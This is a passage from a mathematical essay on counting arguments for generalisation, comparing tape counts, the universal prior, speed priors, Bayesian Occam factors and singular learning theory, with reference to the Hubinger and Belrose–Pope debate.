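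Giving every tape equal weight is thus an assumption of indifference, just as giving every function equal weight is, and Belrose and Pope reject such assumptions in general. One of them defended the function count by suggesting that the set of functions on a range of whole numbers is a well-defined mathematical object, which it clearly is. Hubinger replied that a formalism that predicts overfitting is bad for understanding neural networks, since the most basic thing it should get right is that they generalise.

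That is a good reason to drop the function count, but a weaker reason to adopt the tape count. If a formalism is chosen because it predicts generalisation, that prediction is not independent evidence for it. Independent evidence would have to come from the networks themselves, for example from finding that many changes to a network's weights leave its function unchanged.

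## Counting programs of unlimited length

The 100-bit tape limited every program to 100 bits. To remove the limit, suppose the tape has a left end but no right end, and someone fills it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The computer works as before and stops reading once it has a complete program.

Counting no longer distinguishes the candidates, because the set of endless tapes that begin with the program for the line has the same infinite cardinality as the set that begin with a lookup table fitting the training points. We can instead compare the sets using the probability measure given by the coin tosses. A tape begins with a given string of k bits with probability 2^-k, because the coin has to land the right way k times. A program of k bits therefore has weight 2^-k, whatever follows it.

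The 20-bit program for the line has weight 2^-20, and each complete 74-bit lookup table has weight 2^-74. The 2^32 tables that fit the eight training points have a combined weight of 2^32 × 2^-74 = 2^-42, which is smaller than the weight of the line's program by a factor of 2^22.

This is the same factor as on the 100-bit tapes, because each program's share of the tapes is the same at every tape length that can hold the program.

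Hubinger gave a general version of this calculation in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. One program takes n bits and then stops. Another takes 2n bits for its main logic and m more to specify what it does on unseen inputs. If we count only the bits that the programs use, we get one version of the short program and 2^m versions of the long one. On an endless tape, the short program has weight 2^-n, and all versions of the long one together have weight 2^m × 2^-(2n+m) = 2^-2n. The 2^m factor cancels, so freedom on unseen inputs gives the long program no advantage.

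In the same comment, Hubinger wrote that counting arguments strongly predict that a learner won't memorise, "but only when you do them over infinite bitstrings". Taken literally, this is wrong, since the count on 100-bit tapes gives the same prediction. He later clarified that he objected to Belrose and Pope's finite analysis because it "does not yield any well-defined mathematical object at all", and certainly none that would predict generalisation. He did not mean that there is a finite case and an infinite case and that they should have used the infinite one.

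The first half of this objection is hard to maintain, since the function count is well defined when there are finitely many inputs and outputs. The second half is correct. The function count goes wrong because it omits the bits a short program leaves unused. This mistake is possible with a tape of any length, but the unused bits are harder to overlook when every program leaves infinitely many of them.

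### Why the weights add up to at most one

Weights of 2^-k for programs of length k can serve as probabilities only if they sum to at most 1. If every finite string of bits were a program, the sum would be infinite, because the 2^k strings of each length k would contribute a total of 1.

The computer avoids this by stopping. Once it has a complete program, it never looks at the next bit, so no complete program can be the beginning of a longer one. Mathematicians call a set of strings with this property prefix-free. For any prefix-free set of programs, the *Kraft inequality* holds:

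Σ 2^-|p| ≤ 1,

where |p| is the length of program p and the sum runs over all programs in the set.

The proof compares the programs of at most L bits with the 2^L tapes of length L. A program of k bits begins 2^(L−k) of these tapes. No tape begins with two different programs, because no program is the beginning of another. The numbers 2^(L−k) for all these programs therefore add up to at most 2^L, and dividing by 2^L gives the inequality for programs of up to L bits. Since this works for every L, the inequality holds for all the programs together.

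For example, if the complete programs are 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1. If the computer did not accept 10 as a program, the weights would add up to 3/4, and a quarter of all tapes would produce nothing.

On a universal computer, some tapes produce no output because their programs run forever, so the weights of the possible outputs add up to less than 1. These weights form a *semimeasure*, which is like a probability distribution except that its total may be less than 1. Dividing every weight by the total gives a proper distribution and leaves all ratios unchanged, including the factor of 2^22.

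Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* derives the universal prior for outputs that may go on without end. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence by updating this prior on what one has seen so far. Lang uses a machine that writes output while it is still reading and never erases it. The probability that the output begins with 01, for example, is the sum of the probabilities that it begins with 010, that it begins with 011, and that the machine writes 01 and then nothing more. Lang compares this last case to the possibility that a universe ends at any moment.

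Lang also notes that if fair coin tosses produced the history of the world directly, nobody could predict the future from the past, but that prediction becomes possible if the tosses produce a program and the program produces the history. The function count resembles the first case, since each output is an independent random draw, while the tape count resembles the second, since only the program is random.

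The universal prior cannot be computed exactly. One can estimate it from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^-|p| to the weight of an output whenever a program p halts with that output. The estimate rises towards the true value, but there is no general way to know how close it is. A 15-bit program that has run for a million years might still print the line's outputs tomorrow, which would raise the estimate for the line from about 2^-20 to about 2^-15. Belrose and Pope call the prior "provably unrealizable in the real world" for this reason. Whether it could still usefully approximate something that networks do depends on how networks behave.

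### One short program or many long ones

On an endless tape, the computer doesn't read any padding after the end of the line's program, and the weight of 2^-20 already includes that padding. Padding that the computer does read makes the program longer, so the weights of these longer programs have to be summed separately.

Suppose the computer has four instructions that do nothing, each 5 bits long, and any number of them may precede any program. With n of them in front, the line has 4^n programs of 20 + 5n bits, with a total weight of 4^n × 2^-(20+5n) = 2^-20/8^n. Adding this up over all n gives 8/7 × 2^-20, so the infinitely many padded programs add only a seventh to the weight of the shortest one. The lookup tables also gain a seventh, so the ratio between the two stays at 2^22.

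The *coding theorem* shows that something similar holds for every output. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x, a quantity known as the Kolmogorov complexity of x, and let m(x) be the total weight of all programs that produce x. Then

2^-K(x) ≤ m(x) ≤ c × 2^-K(x),

where c depends on the computer but not on x. The left-hand inequality is immediate, because the shortest program is one of those in the total. The right-hand one rules out an output that has great weight only because it has a vast number of long programs.

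The proof builds a short program for any output that has a lot of weight. A fixed program runs all programs in parallel and keeps a running total for each output, as in the approximation above. Each time the total for x passes a new level 2^-k, the fixed program reserves a code word of k + 1 bits for x. The code words reserved for x have a total weight of at most m(x), so those for all outputs have a total weight of at most 1, and they can always be chosen so that none is the beginning of another. The fixed program followed by the shortest code word for x is itself a program for x, and its length exceeds log2(1/m(x)) by at most a constant.

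For a single output, counting descriptions and measuring the shortest description give the same answer up to the factor c. The theorem does not cover classes of outputs. In the example, each lookup table takes 74 bits, and the line outweighs any one table by a factor of 2^54. The whole class of tables weighs 2^32 times as much as any one of them, so the line outweighs memorisation in general by a factor of only 2^22. Comparing only the simplest solution of each kind can miss a factor of the order of 2^32.

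The theorem applies to the functions in the example because each is a row of sixteen 4-bit outputs, which is a finite string of 64 bits. A function on all the whole numbers, however, has infinitely many outputs. To keep a running total for such a function, the procedure in the proof would have to recognise when two programs agree on every input, which no algorithm can do in general. Lang thinks the theorem probably fails for such functions, unless someone finds a quite different proof. If it does fail, a function might have great weight because of its many long programs without having any short one. Simplicity and number of implementations would then be different properties, and an argument for one would not automatically support the other.

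### Equal weights on an infinite list

A uniform distribution over N hypotheses gives each one weight 1/N, but no uniform distribution exists over an infinite list. If every hypothesis has the same weight ε > 0, any collection of more than 1/ε hypotheses has total weight greater than 1. If ε is zero, the whole list has total weight 0. All finite programs can be put on an infinite list, for example in order of length, so there is no uniform distribution over them.

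The same reasoning applies to unequal weights. At most 1,000 hypotheses can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more, and only finitely many can reach any given positive weight. Every program longer than the longest of these has less weight. Any normalised prior over all finite programs must therefore assign weights that approach zero as programs get longer, even if whoever chose it has no interest in simplicity.

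The requirement that the weights tail off implies very little about any particular comparison, so it does not prove Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more belief. Suppose each program has a weight of 2^-length, and we swap the weights of the 20-bit program for the line and the 74-bit table for the jumble. The total is unchanged and the weights still tail off, but the jumble's table now outweighs the line's program by a factor of 2^54. We could put the weights of the first million programs on the list in any order and still meet the requirement. It applies only in the limit, and every hypothesis a learner works with has a finite position on the list.

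The tail also doesn't have to fall at any particular rate. Someone could pick one program at each length n, give it weight 1/(2n(n+1)), which uses half the total, and spread the other half over the remaining programs. The chosen 74-bit program would then have about one-thirteenth of the weight of the chosen 20-bit program, whereas under the universal prior it would have 1/2^54 of the weight.

The argument also doesn't depend on listing programs by length, because the weights must tail off along the list however the programs are ordered. If a list puts a billion lookup tables ahead of the program for the line, the argument guarantees only that hypotheses very far down that list get little weight, which doesn't support a preference for simplicity.

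The strong preference for the line comes from filling the tape by coin tosses. Suppose someone chooses the length n of the tape with probability 1/(n(n+1)) and then fills the tape by tossing a fair coin. The tape has room for the line's program with probability 1/20 and for a lookup table with probability 1/74. The line then has weight 2^-20/20 and the fitting tables together have weight 2^-42/74, so the line's weight is greater by a factor of 3.7 × 2^22. This distribution over lengths falls off slowly and contributes only the 3.7. The factor of 2^22 arises because all tapes of the same length have equal weight, which one can assume just as well when there are only finitely many tapes.

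### Indifference between tapes and between programs

Hubinger described his version of the counting argument as indifference across all infinite bitstrings. He called this a precise notion from theoretical computer science, not an arbitrary way of dividing up the possibilities. Belrose replied that the phrase was a misnomer, because nobody can construct a normalised probability measure that gives every infinite bitstring the same probability. In Belrose's view, Hubinger was using a measure that gives exponentially more weight to shorter programs, and this measure makes substantive assumptions about what is likely.

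Hubinger answered that this misunderstood the derivation. The prior is indifferent in that each new bit on the tape is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the exponential weights follow from that. Belrose knew the derivation but still would not call the result an indifference prior, arguing that the bias towards short programs comes from requiring programs to halt. Belrose added that the disagreement might be about terminology.

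Part of the trouble is that infinite tapes and finite programs are different sets. Belrose's first claim is false for infinite tapes. To match a particular infinite tape, a fair coin must land the right way k times for every k, so the tape's probability is at most 2^-k for every k and is therefore zero. Every tape has the same probability, and the total is still 1, because there are too many infinite tapes to list and the argument about infinite lists does not apply to them. This equality does not by itself distinguish the fair coin, since a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time also gives each infinite tape probability zero. But the fair coin gives the only measure on infinite tapes under which any two beginnings of the same length have the same probability.

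The claim is true of finite programs. There is no uniform distribution over them, and weights of 2^-length are far from equal. Both were therefore partly right about the same mathematical object, and whether to call it "indifference" depends on whether one is considering tapes or programs.

Belrose's point about halting is less convincing. In the example, every program for the line or for a lookup table finishes quickly, yet their weights are still 2^-20 and 2^-74. This difference comes from the chance of tossing each program's bits. Excluding tapes on which the computer never finishes can't create a preference for one finished program over another, because it divides all the remaining weights by the same number.

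But counting tapes rather than programs is a substantive assumption, as Belrose suspected, and it can decide the outcome. If we count each program once, up to some large maximum length, the computer with the four do-nothing instructions has roughly 1,000 to 4,000 programs that store a table for every line program, depending on the exact limit. Padding the line programs does not close this gap, because each padding instruction takes 5 bits and offers only four choices. If each program instead counts in proportion to the tapes that begin with it, the line leads by a factor of 2^22. (On a computer that encoded padding more efficiently, the line could also lead in the count of programs.) Someone who is indifferent between programs can thus disagree about the line with someone who is indifferent between tapes, and the idea of indifference gives no reason to choose one over the other.

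### Dependence on the computer

Treating all tapes equally also does not determine what the computer does with them. On a computer that needed 50 bits for the line instead of 20, the line would be as probable as the lookup tables at ten training points and more probable only from the eleventh.

A standard result limits how much the choice of computer can matter. Any universal computer can run another's programs if it first reads an interpreter, a program that translates from one to the other. If the interpreter has c bits, no program gets more than c bits longer. Each training point adds 4 fixed bits to the lookup table, so changing computers can delay the line's lead by at most c/4 points. If the line's program grows from 20 bits to 50, for example, the lead starts 7.5 points later, at 10 points instead of 2.5.

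Enough data will overcome any fixed handicap, so people who use the universal prior often treat the choice of computer as unimportant. The choice can still matter when data is limited. With an interpreter of 1,000 bits, the line could need 250 more training points to overcome its handicap, and the example has only sixteen inputs.

The best-known guarantee for Solomonoff induction has the same limitation. Lang proves that if a computable process generates the data, the total expected error over an endless sequence is at most ln(1/w), where w is that process's prior weight. The error at each step is the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over the two possible next bits. Because the total is finite, the predicted probabilities must approach the true ones in the long run, whichever computer one started with.

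In the example, the sixteen outputs written one after another form a sequence of 64 bits. A predictor that gives every bit a probability of one half has an error of 1/2 at each step, or 32 in total. If the line has weight 2^-20, the total error is at most 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9, which is better than guessing. If the line has weight 2^-50, the bound is about 34.7, so the theorem doesn't guarantee better predictions than guessing over these sixteen inputs.

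A computer can also mislead a learner without a long interpreter. For example, we can modify the computer on which the line takes a 20-bit program. The new computer returns the jumble's outputs if the first bit on the tape is 0, and otherwise runs the rest of the tape as the original would. It is still universal, and every old program is only one bit longer on it. But the jumble now has a weight of at least 1/2, while the line has a weight of 2^-21.

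The jumble matches the line at inputs 0 to 7, so the eight training points don't rule it out, and it has 2^20 times the weight of the line's program. The learner is therefore almost certain that the output at input 8 will be 3. Once it sees an 8 there, it rules out the jumble and favours the line from then on. The bad choice causes only one mistake in this case, and the long-run guarantee still holds. But a learner that receives only the first eight outputs predicts the wrong output at input 8.

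Hubinger's exercise specifies a "reasonable" universal prior, which presumably excludes a computer like this one. He acknowledged that the choice of computer remains open and proposed choosing one whose prior is as close as possible to one that generalises well in practice, since machine learning generalises well. But a computer chosen this way can't help explain why networks generalise.

Requiring the computer itself to be simple would still leave a choice to make, because a computer's simplicity is the length of its description in some language, and a language for describing computers is in effect another computer that someone has to choose. Belrose objected that Hubinger wrote as though "simple" had one objective meaning, whereas Belrose considers simplicity always relative to a subjective prior. Lang, who is much more favourable to the universal prior, also finds its dependence on a particular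 machine unnatural, and therefore regards it as a useful model but doubts that it describes how the world came about.

A more modest defense of the choice is that someone who already trusts common programming languages as a rough guide to what is plausible has reason to expect the line. But this trust comes from experience with the world, not from the coin tosses.

### Limits on running time

The universal prior does not depend on how long a program runs. It gives the same weight to a 20-bit program that finishes at once and one that needs a trillion years. A *speed prior* penalises or excludes slow programs. Another participant questioned how Hubinger was counting the implementations of an AI model. Hubinger replied that an infinite tape would allow countably many, but that he usually prefers priors that cap total computation so that only finitely many remain. He named speed priors and priors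 over circuits as more realistic choices that one can still reason about.

A simple way to penalise slow programs is to divide each program's weight by the number of steps it takes. Suppose the line's program takes 32 steps and a lookup table takes 128. The line's weight falls from 2^-20 to 2^-25 and the fitting tables' weight falls from 2^-42 to 2^-49, so the line's lead grows from a factor of 2^22 to a factor of 2^24. The penalty makes little difference for a rule as easy to compute as y = x.

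A prior that favours fast programs can reverse the result for a rule that is short to write but slow to run. If a 20-bit rule takes 2^30 steps, about a billion, its weight falls to 2^-50, half the lookup tables' 2^-49. Looking up a stored answer is fast, however hard the answer was to work out. Such a prior therefore gives memorisation an advantage that it doesn't have under the universal prior, and the advantage is greatest for problems whose solutions take the most computation.

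A strict cap excludes every program that has not returned an output within T steps. If the computer reads one bit per step, no program can be longer than T bits, so there are fewer than 2^(T+1) programs. One can then compute all the weights in principle by running each program for T steps and checking what it returns. A cap of 60 steps admits the line's 32-step program but excludes the lookup table, which takes 128 steps. A cap of a million steps admits both but excludes the slow rule.

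Under such a cap, only the first T bits of the tape can affect anything, so the count is again over 2^T equally weighted tapes, as with 100-bit tapes, but with a time limit. A uniform distribution over programs, which is impossible when there are infinitely many, also becomes possible again. Anyone who prefers to weight tapes equally rather than programs therefore needs another reason, such as evidence that the learner arrives at its solutions by something like random bits.

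## Fitted parameters and unspecified parameters

In the count of 100-bit tapes, every free bit added to a solution's weight. In curve fitting, a "free parameter" usually means a number that is fitted to the data, and having many of them counts against a model. These two uses of "free" are nearly opposite, because a *fitted* parameter must take a particular value to match the data, while an *unspecified* parameter may take any value in its range.

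How many of a model's parameters end up fitted depends on the data and on how the model turns parameters into outputs, so the total number of parameters does not determine it.

### Ten coefficients and five points

A polynomial of degree nine or less has ten coefficients:

f(x) = w0 + w1x + w2x² + … + w9x⁹.

Suppose the training data are five points on the line y = x, at x = −1, −1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1. Each point imposes one equation on the coefficients. Five independent equations leave a five-dimensional set of exact fits, and all of them have the form

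f(x) = x + x(x² − 1)(x² − 1/4) q(x),

where q is any polynomial of degree four or less. The second term is zero at every training input, so the data say nothing about q's five coefficients. The line is the one fit with q = 0. A single point has no volume in a five-dimensional space, so a learner that picks a fit in proportion to volume returns the line with probability zero.

Such a learner rarely even comes close to the line. If it draws each of q's coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1, its output at x = 2 typically differs from the line's value by about 240, and only one fit in 360 comes within 1 of that value.

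The line occupies less of the space than the arbitrary fits because all ten of its coefficients must be right, including the eight that must be zero, while an arbitrary fit has to satisfy only five equations. If the acceptable values for each coefficient or equation cover a hundredth of the range, the line occupies about 100^-10 of the space and all the fits together occupy about 100^-5. On the 100-bit tapes, the line had the larger share because it fixed only 20 bits, while the lookup table fixed 42.

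Every list of coefficients gives a different function, because two different polynomials of degree nine or less can agree at no more than nine inputs. Polynomials therefore have no equivalent of unread tape, and counting coefficient settings is much like counting functions. The five unspecified directions resemble the last eight entries of the lookup table, since moving the coefficients along them changes the outputs on unseen inputs.

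### The Occam factor

Bayesian model comparison restores the preference for the line by treating each degree as a separate model with its own coefficients. It ranks models by their *evidence*, the probability that a model gives to the data before anyone has tuned its parameters:

P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | w, M) P(w | M) dw.

Here D is the data, M the model and w its parameters. Suppose M has one parameter, with a flat prior over a range of width W. The prior density is then 1/W. If the parameter fits the data about equally well within an interval of width δ and very badly elsewhere, the integral is roughly

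P(D | M) ≈ (probability of the data at the best fit) × δ/W.

The ratio δ/W is called the *Occam factor*. MacKay (1991) applied it to neural networks in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*. When the data constrain several parameters separately, their Occam factors multiply.

If δ/W is 1/100, a fitted parameter divides the evidence by 100, a penalty of log2(100), or about 6.6 bits. If the data leave the parameter undetermined, δ equals W, so the factor is 1 and there is no penalty. This agrees with the tape count, where a free bit does not change the share of tapes that fit.

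A line has two coefficients and a penalty of about 13.3 bits. A quartic (degree four) has five coefficients and a penalty of 33.2 bits for the same perfect fit, which favors the line by a factor of a million. A polynomial of degree nine also has a penalty of about 33 bits, because five points can determine only five of its ten coefficients.

This estimate assumes that the data constrain each coefficient separately, which is not quite true. If every coefficient has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the measurements have normal noise with standard deviation 0.01, we can calculate the evidence exactly. The results for the five points above are as follows.

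| Degree of the rival | Its coefficients | Factor by which the line's evidence is larger |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 94 |
| 3 | 4 | 4,400 |
| 4 | 5 | 80,000 |
| 9 | 10 | 410,000 |

Going from two coefficients to five costs a factor of 80,000, while the next five cost only another factor of 5. MacKay's framework includes a measure of the effective number of parameters, meaning those that the data determine. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a common version of it,

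N = Σ h/(h + α),

where the h are the curvatures of the loss in its different directions and α is the strength of the prior. A direction that the data determine sharply contributes almost 1, and a flat direction contributes 0. For the polynomial of degree nine, N is just under 5.

The line's lead depends on the prior range. Doubling the range of every coefficient adds two bits to the line's penalty and five to the quartic's, so it multiplies the line's lead by 8. *Bayesian model selection*, a set of course notes, states that the prior range will generally be much larger than the uncertainty the data permit. That is usually reasonable, but it doesn't specify how much larger the range should be, and someone who chooses very wide ranges will find strong evidence for models with few parameters.

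As data accumulate, the interval of good values for a fitted parameter usually narrows in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. Each parameter then costs ½ log n, plus a constant. Adding these costs for k parameters gives the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC):

−log P(D | M) ≈ n × (average loss at the best fit) + (k/2) log n.

The loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that example. With 10,000 examples, ½ log2(n) is 6.6 bits, the same as for a ratio of 1/100. But the BIC penalizes every parameter as though the data had determined its value. It would count all ten coefficients of the degree-nine polynomial even with only five data points, and in other models it would count parameters that never affect the output.

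### When the degree has no upper limit

No prior can give equal weight to infinitely many degrees. One prior gives degree d a weight of 1/((d + 1)(d + 2)), which sums to 1 over all degrees d ≥ 0. Lines then have weight 1/6 and all higher degrees together have 1/3, so the prior odds are 2 to 1 against the line. After the five data points, the odds are about 180 to 1 in its favour, and nearly all the remaining probability belongs to parabolas. Other slowly decreasing weights would give similar results. For the quartic to end up as probable as the line, the prior would have to give degree four 80,000 times the weight of degree one.

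A larger assumption is that lines have any prior weight. In the ten-coefficient space, the set of lines has zero volume, because all eight higher coefficients must be exactly zero. Mixing over degrees gives this set positive probability. *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), a post on a statistics blog, objects to calculations that give, say, a 60 per cent probability that a coefficient is exactly zero. It recommends keeping the term and shrinking its coefficient continuously towards zero.

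Wilson uses this kind of shrinkage. He adds a penalty Σ γ^j wj² to the loss, with γ greater than 1, so that higher powers of x are penalized more. This amounts to a normal prior whose variance falls with each power. Wilson says that a large polynomial with this penalty will fit points on a line with the line itself, because every other exact fit has a larger penalty. This is only approximately true, because the exact fit with the smallest penalty moves a tiny part of the slope into higher powers. With γ = 10 and the five points above, the coefficient of x falls short of 1 by about six millionths. The exact line still has probability zero under this prior, but functions very close to it have a great deal of probability.

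Wilson's prior also removes most of the objection to high degrees. In a textbook by Christopher Bishop, the evidence favours a polynomial of intermediate degree. Wilson attributes this result to a prior that gives every coefficient the same variance, and the table above uses such a prior. Under it, the line's lead over degree d keeps growing, roughly in proportion to d for large d, because each extra term widens the range of outputs at x = −1 and x = 1. If the variances shrink fast enough, the extra terms barely widen this range, so raising the degree further adds little to the line's lead.

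Prior weight also appears in a guarantee about new cases. Wilson states a standard theorem for a countable list of hypotheses. If the losses lie between 0 and 1 and the n examples are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ every hypothesis h satisfies

true risk ≤ empirical error + √((log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ)/(2n)),

where δ is now the allowed chance of failure. For example, take 1,000 examples with yes-or-no labels. A rule with prior weight 2^-20 that fits them all has a true risk of at most about 9 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A lookup table that fixes 1,000 labels has a weight of at most 2^-1,000, and its bound is no better than 59 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

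This theorem holds for any prior someone fixes before seeing the data, even one that gives the most weight to complicated functions, so it doesn't justify a preference for simple hypotheses. Its guarantee is stronger when the prior favors hypotheses that turn out to fit the data, whether or not they are simple. The theorem also assumes independent examples, so it doesn't apply to the sixteen-input problem.

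### Models with redundant parameters

In many models, unlike polynomials, different parameter settings compute the same function. Suppose the true function is y = 0 and the input x is equally likely to be −1 or 1. In the model y = abx, with a and b between −1 and 1, every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is correct. These settings form a cross, and the model's average squared error is a²b². The model y = a + bx also has two parameters, but only a = b = 0 is correct, and the average squared error is a² + b².

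We can compare the shares of the square [−1, 1]² on which the error is at most ε = 10^-4. For the error a² + b², this region is a disc of radius 0.01, with an area of about 0.000314. The square has area 4, so the disc's share is about 0.00008.

For a²b², the condition is |ab| ≤ 0.01. If |a| is at most 0.01, b can be anything. For larger |a|, |b| can be at most 0.01/|a|. The share is therefore

0.01 + ∫ 0.01/a da (from 0.01 to 1) = 0.01 × (1 + ln 100) ≈ 0.056.

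The two models have the same number of parameters, but the redundant one has about 700 times as much of its volume close to the correct function.

*Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, generalises this comparison. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, state its central volume law. If the error is an analytic function of the parameters (one that a power series describes near every point), then for small ε

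volume with error at most ε ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, and m is its multiplicity. Halving the tolerance ε divides the volume by about 2^λ, so each halving requires about λ more bits of precision.

| Error | Share with error at most 10^-4 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 0.00008 | 1 | 1 |
| a² (b has no effect) | 0.01 | 1/2 | 1 |
| a²b² | 0.056 | 1/2 | 2 |
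| a⁴ (b has no effect) | 0.1 | 1/4 | 1 |

The last row shows that λ can be less than half the number of fitted parameters. Only a has to be near zero, and the error grows so slowly as a moves away from zero that a needs little precision.

The exact definition uses the integral of K^z over the parameters, weighted by the prior, where K is the error and z is a complex number. The integral becomes infinite at certain negative values of z, and λ is the distance from zero to the nearest of them. For a²b² on the square, the integral is 1/(2z + 1)², which becomes infinite at z = −1/2, so λ is 1/2. The square in the denominator makes m equal to 2.

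Statisticians call a model *regular* if different parameters always give different predictions and every small change in the parameters has a measurable effect on them. In a regular model with k parameters, λ is k/2. Other models are *singular*, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) counts most models in machine learning among them. For these, Watanabe's formula replaces the BIC:

−log P(D | M) ≈ n × (average loss at the best parameters) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

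After n examples, the parameters that remain plausible are roughly those with error below 1/n, and their share of the prior is about n^-λ. The negative logarithm of that share gives the λ log n term, so 2λ takes the place of the number of fitted parameters. With 10,000 examples, the penalty is 13.6 bits for the disc in the example and 4.2 bits for the cross, whereas the BIC penalty would be 13.3 bits for both.

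Redundancy also favours some functions over others. In the model y = abx, 5.6% of parameter settings give a slope within 0.01 of 0, eight times the 0.7% that give a slope within 0.01 of 1/2. If the slope were a single parameter with a uniform prior, the two shares would be equal.

A suitable redundancy can even restore the line among polynomials. Let one extra parameter s multiply all the terms above the first power:

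f(x) = w0 + w1x + s(w2x² + … + w9x⁹).

If s = 0, the eight higher coefficients have no effect. The line then needs only three fitted parameters (s = 0, w0 = 0 and w1 = 1), while fits with s well away from zero still have to satisfy five equations. As the tolerance ε tightens, the volume near the line shrinks as ε^(3/2) and the volume near the other fits shrinks as ε^(5/2). Ignoring constants, the volume near the line is on the order of 10,000 times larger at ε = 10^-4. Setting s to zero leaves the higher coefficients free to take any value, just as ending a program early leaves the rest of the tape free.

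Because the formula adds a loss term to λ log n, it can favour a simple but inaccurate solution when data are scarce. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge point out in *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) that more data can reverse this preference. For example, suppose one solution has λ = 2, and another has λ = 5 but a loss that is lower by 0.01 per example. The formula favours the first solution up to about 2,300 examples, where 0.01n overtakes 3 ln n, and the second beyond that.

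The law describes the limit as ε approaches zero, which may be far from the errors that matter in practice. Adding 10^-8 × (a² + b²) to the error a²b² changes λ from 1/2 to 1 but makes no visible difference to the volume at ε = 10^-4. The new exponent appears only when ε is well below 10^-8, or with far more than a hundred million examples. *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform* describes networks with many neurons in which the leading term is a numerical integral over the distribution of neurons, not the rational number that the theory predicts.

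### Attempts to connect λ with program length

Both λ and program length measure how much of a description has to be right. The simplest proven connection between them relies on unused parts of a program. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, follows a table that gives a symbol to write, a next state and a direction to move for each pair of tape symbol and internal state. Clift and colleagues replaced each entry with a probability distribution, so the possible tables form a continuous space with a learning coefficient.

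Suppose the table has room for N symbols and M states, and some machine solves the task with only N′ symbols and M′ states. It never consults the rows for the other pairs, so their entries are unspecified. Each row has N + M adjustable numbers, which means that at most M′N′(M + N) numbers are fitted. Clift and colleagues conclude that

λ ≤ ½(M + N)c,

where c is the smallest value of M′N′ for any machine that solves the task. They treat c as a form of Kolmogorov complexity, although it counts states times symbols instead of the bits of a program.

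This bound can be very loose. In one of Clift and colleagues' tasks, a machine with three symbols and two states must decide whether a string contains the letter A. The space has 30 parameters, so a regular model would have λ = 15, and the bound is also 15 for a machine that uses every row. One solution leaves 14 dimensions unspecified, which lowers the bound to 8. Sampling gave estimates of λ between 3.2 and 8.1, which they present as rough. A second task has 240 parameters, so a regular model would have λ = 120, but the estimates were about 4.

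Part of the gap arises because λ also depends on how a machine uses its table. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) shows that two algorithms with the same predictions can have different geometry around them, so a Bayesian learner can prefer one implementation of a function to another. For example, a program that corrects its own errors may be long and still have a low λ, because small changes to its code have little effect on its output.

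Urdshals and colleagues proved a connection with code length instead of program length. In their scheme, a sender and a receiver already share a model. The sender first sends an approximation of the best-fitting distribution, then the data in a code based on that approximation. A distribution gets a shorter code word if more of the parameter volume lies close to it. For independent data from a source that the model can match exactly, the message exceeds the ideal length by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a term that stays bounded in probability. The proof supports reading λ as a description length, but only relative to the shared model, since the message doesn't include a description of that model.

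Troiani and Murfet extended the connection to the universal prior in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026). They built a machine that turns random bits into samples from a given statistical model. It starts with the whole parameter space and repeatedly picks a smaller cell inside the current one according to the prior. It draws each new data item from the model at the centre of the cell it has reached. At step t the cell is small enough that using its centre changes the log-probability of that item by at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6 over an infinite run, so the machine's probability for any data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the model's evidence.

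The universal prior includes this machine with a fixed weight, so the universal prior's code length for the data is at most the expression in Watanabe's formula plus a term that stays bounded in probability. The theorem covers models that satisfy Watanabe's conditions and have finitely many outcomes, with computable probabilities that stay above some positive minimum.

The result is only an upper bound, and the universal prior can do much better. If the best parameter is a simple number, such as a slope of exactly 1/2, a program can include it once. This adds a fixed amount to the program's length, however many examples arrive, while λ log n keeps growing. Program length and λ therefore enter the bound in different places, so one cannot simply replace the other.

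Daniel Murfet raised a similar objection to a more ambitious proposal, Lucius Bushnaq's 2025 forum post *Proof idea*. The post sketches an argument that Bayesian learning on transformers, with a uniform prior over their parameters, is a form of Solomonoff induction with limits on program length, running time and memory. Some layers of the network would simulate a universal computer, and others would store its program. A shorter program would need fewer storage parameters and leave more of them unspecified, so the uniform prior over parameters would favour short programs.

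Murfet replied that program length usually enters through the choice of prior, and so affects only a constant term, while λ multiplies log n. Treating network weights as codes would not by itself connect program length to λ. After Bushnaq explained how storage parameters become unspecified, Murfet accepted a weaker relation of the form λ ≤ K, where K is the program length. Bushnaq added that the bound also needs a constant multiplier and an allowance for simulating the computer. λ would be lower if the network could compute the same function with fewer specified parameters, which it might. Bushnaq described his proofs at that stage as hasty sketches.

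Standard singular learning theory is also limited to the training distribution, because it assumes that all data come independently from one source and its error K measures mistakes only on that source. Two parameter settings can both have zero error and still disagree on other inputs, as the polynomials through the five points do. In a later post, *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq derives an upper bound on prediction error for Bayesian learning on neural networks that also applies outside the training distribution. The bound is for a learner that weights parameter settings by Bayes' rule, which ordinary training does not do explicitly.

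## Counting the parameter settings of a neural network

A learner that gives equal weight to every parameter setting of a neural network doesn't give equal weight to every function, because many settings can compute the same function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call the rule that takes each setting to its function the *parameter-function map*:

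M: Θ → F, θ ↦ f_θ.

Here Θ is the set of parameter settings, F is the set of functions the network can compute, and f_θ is the function that the setting θ produces. The volume of a function f, written P(f), is the probability that a setting drawn at random from a stated distribution produces f.

### A network with two hidden units

Consider a network with one input x and two hidden units, which are small calculations between the input and the output:

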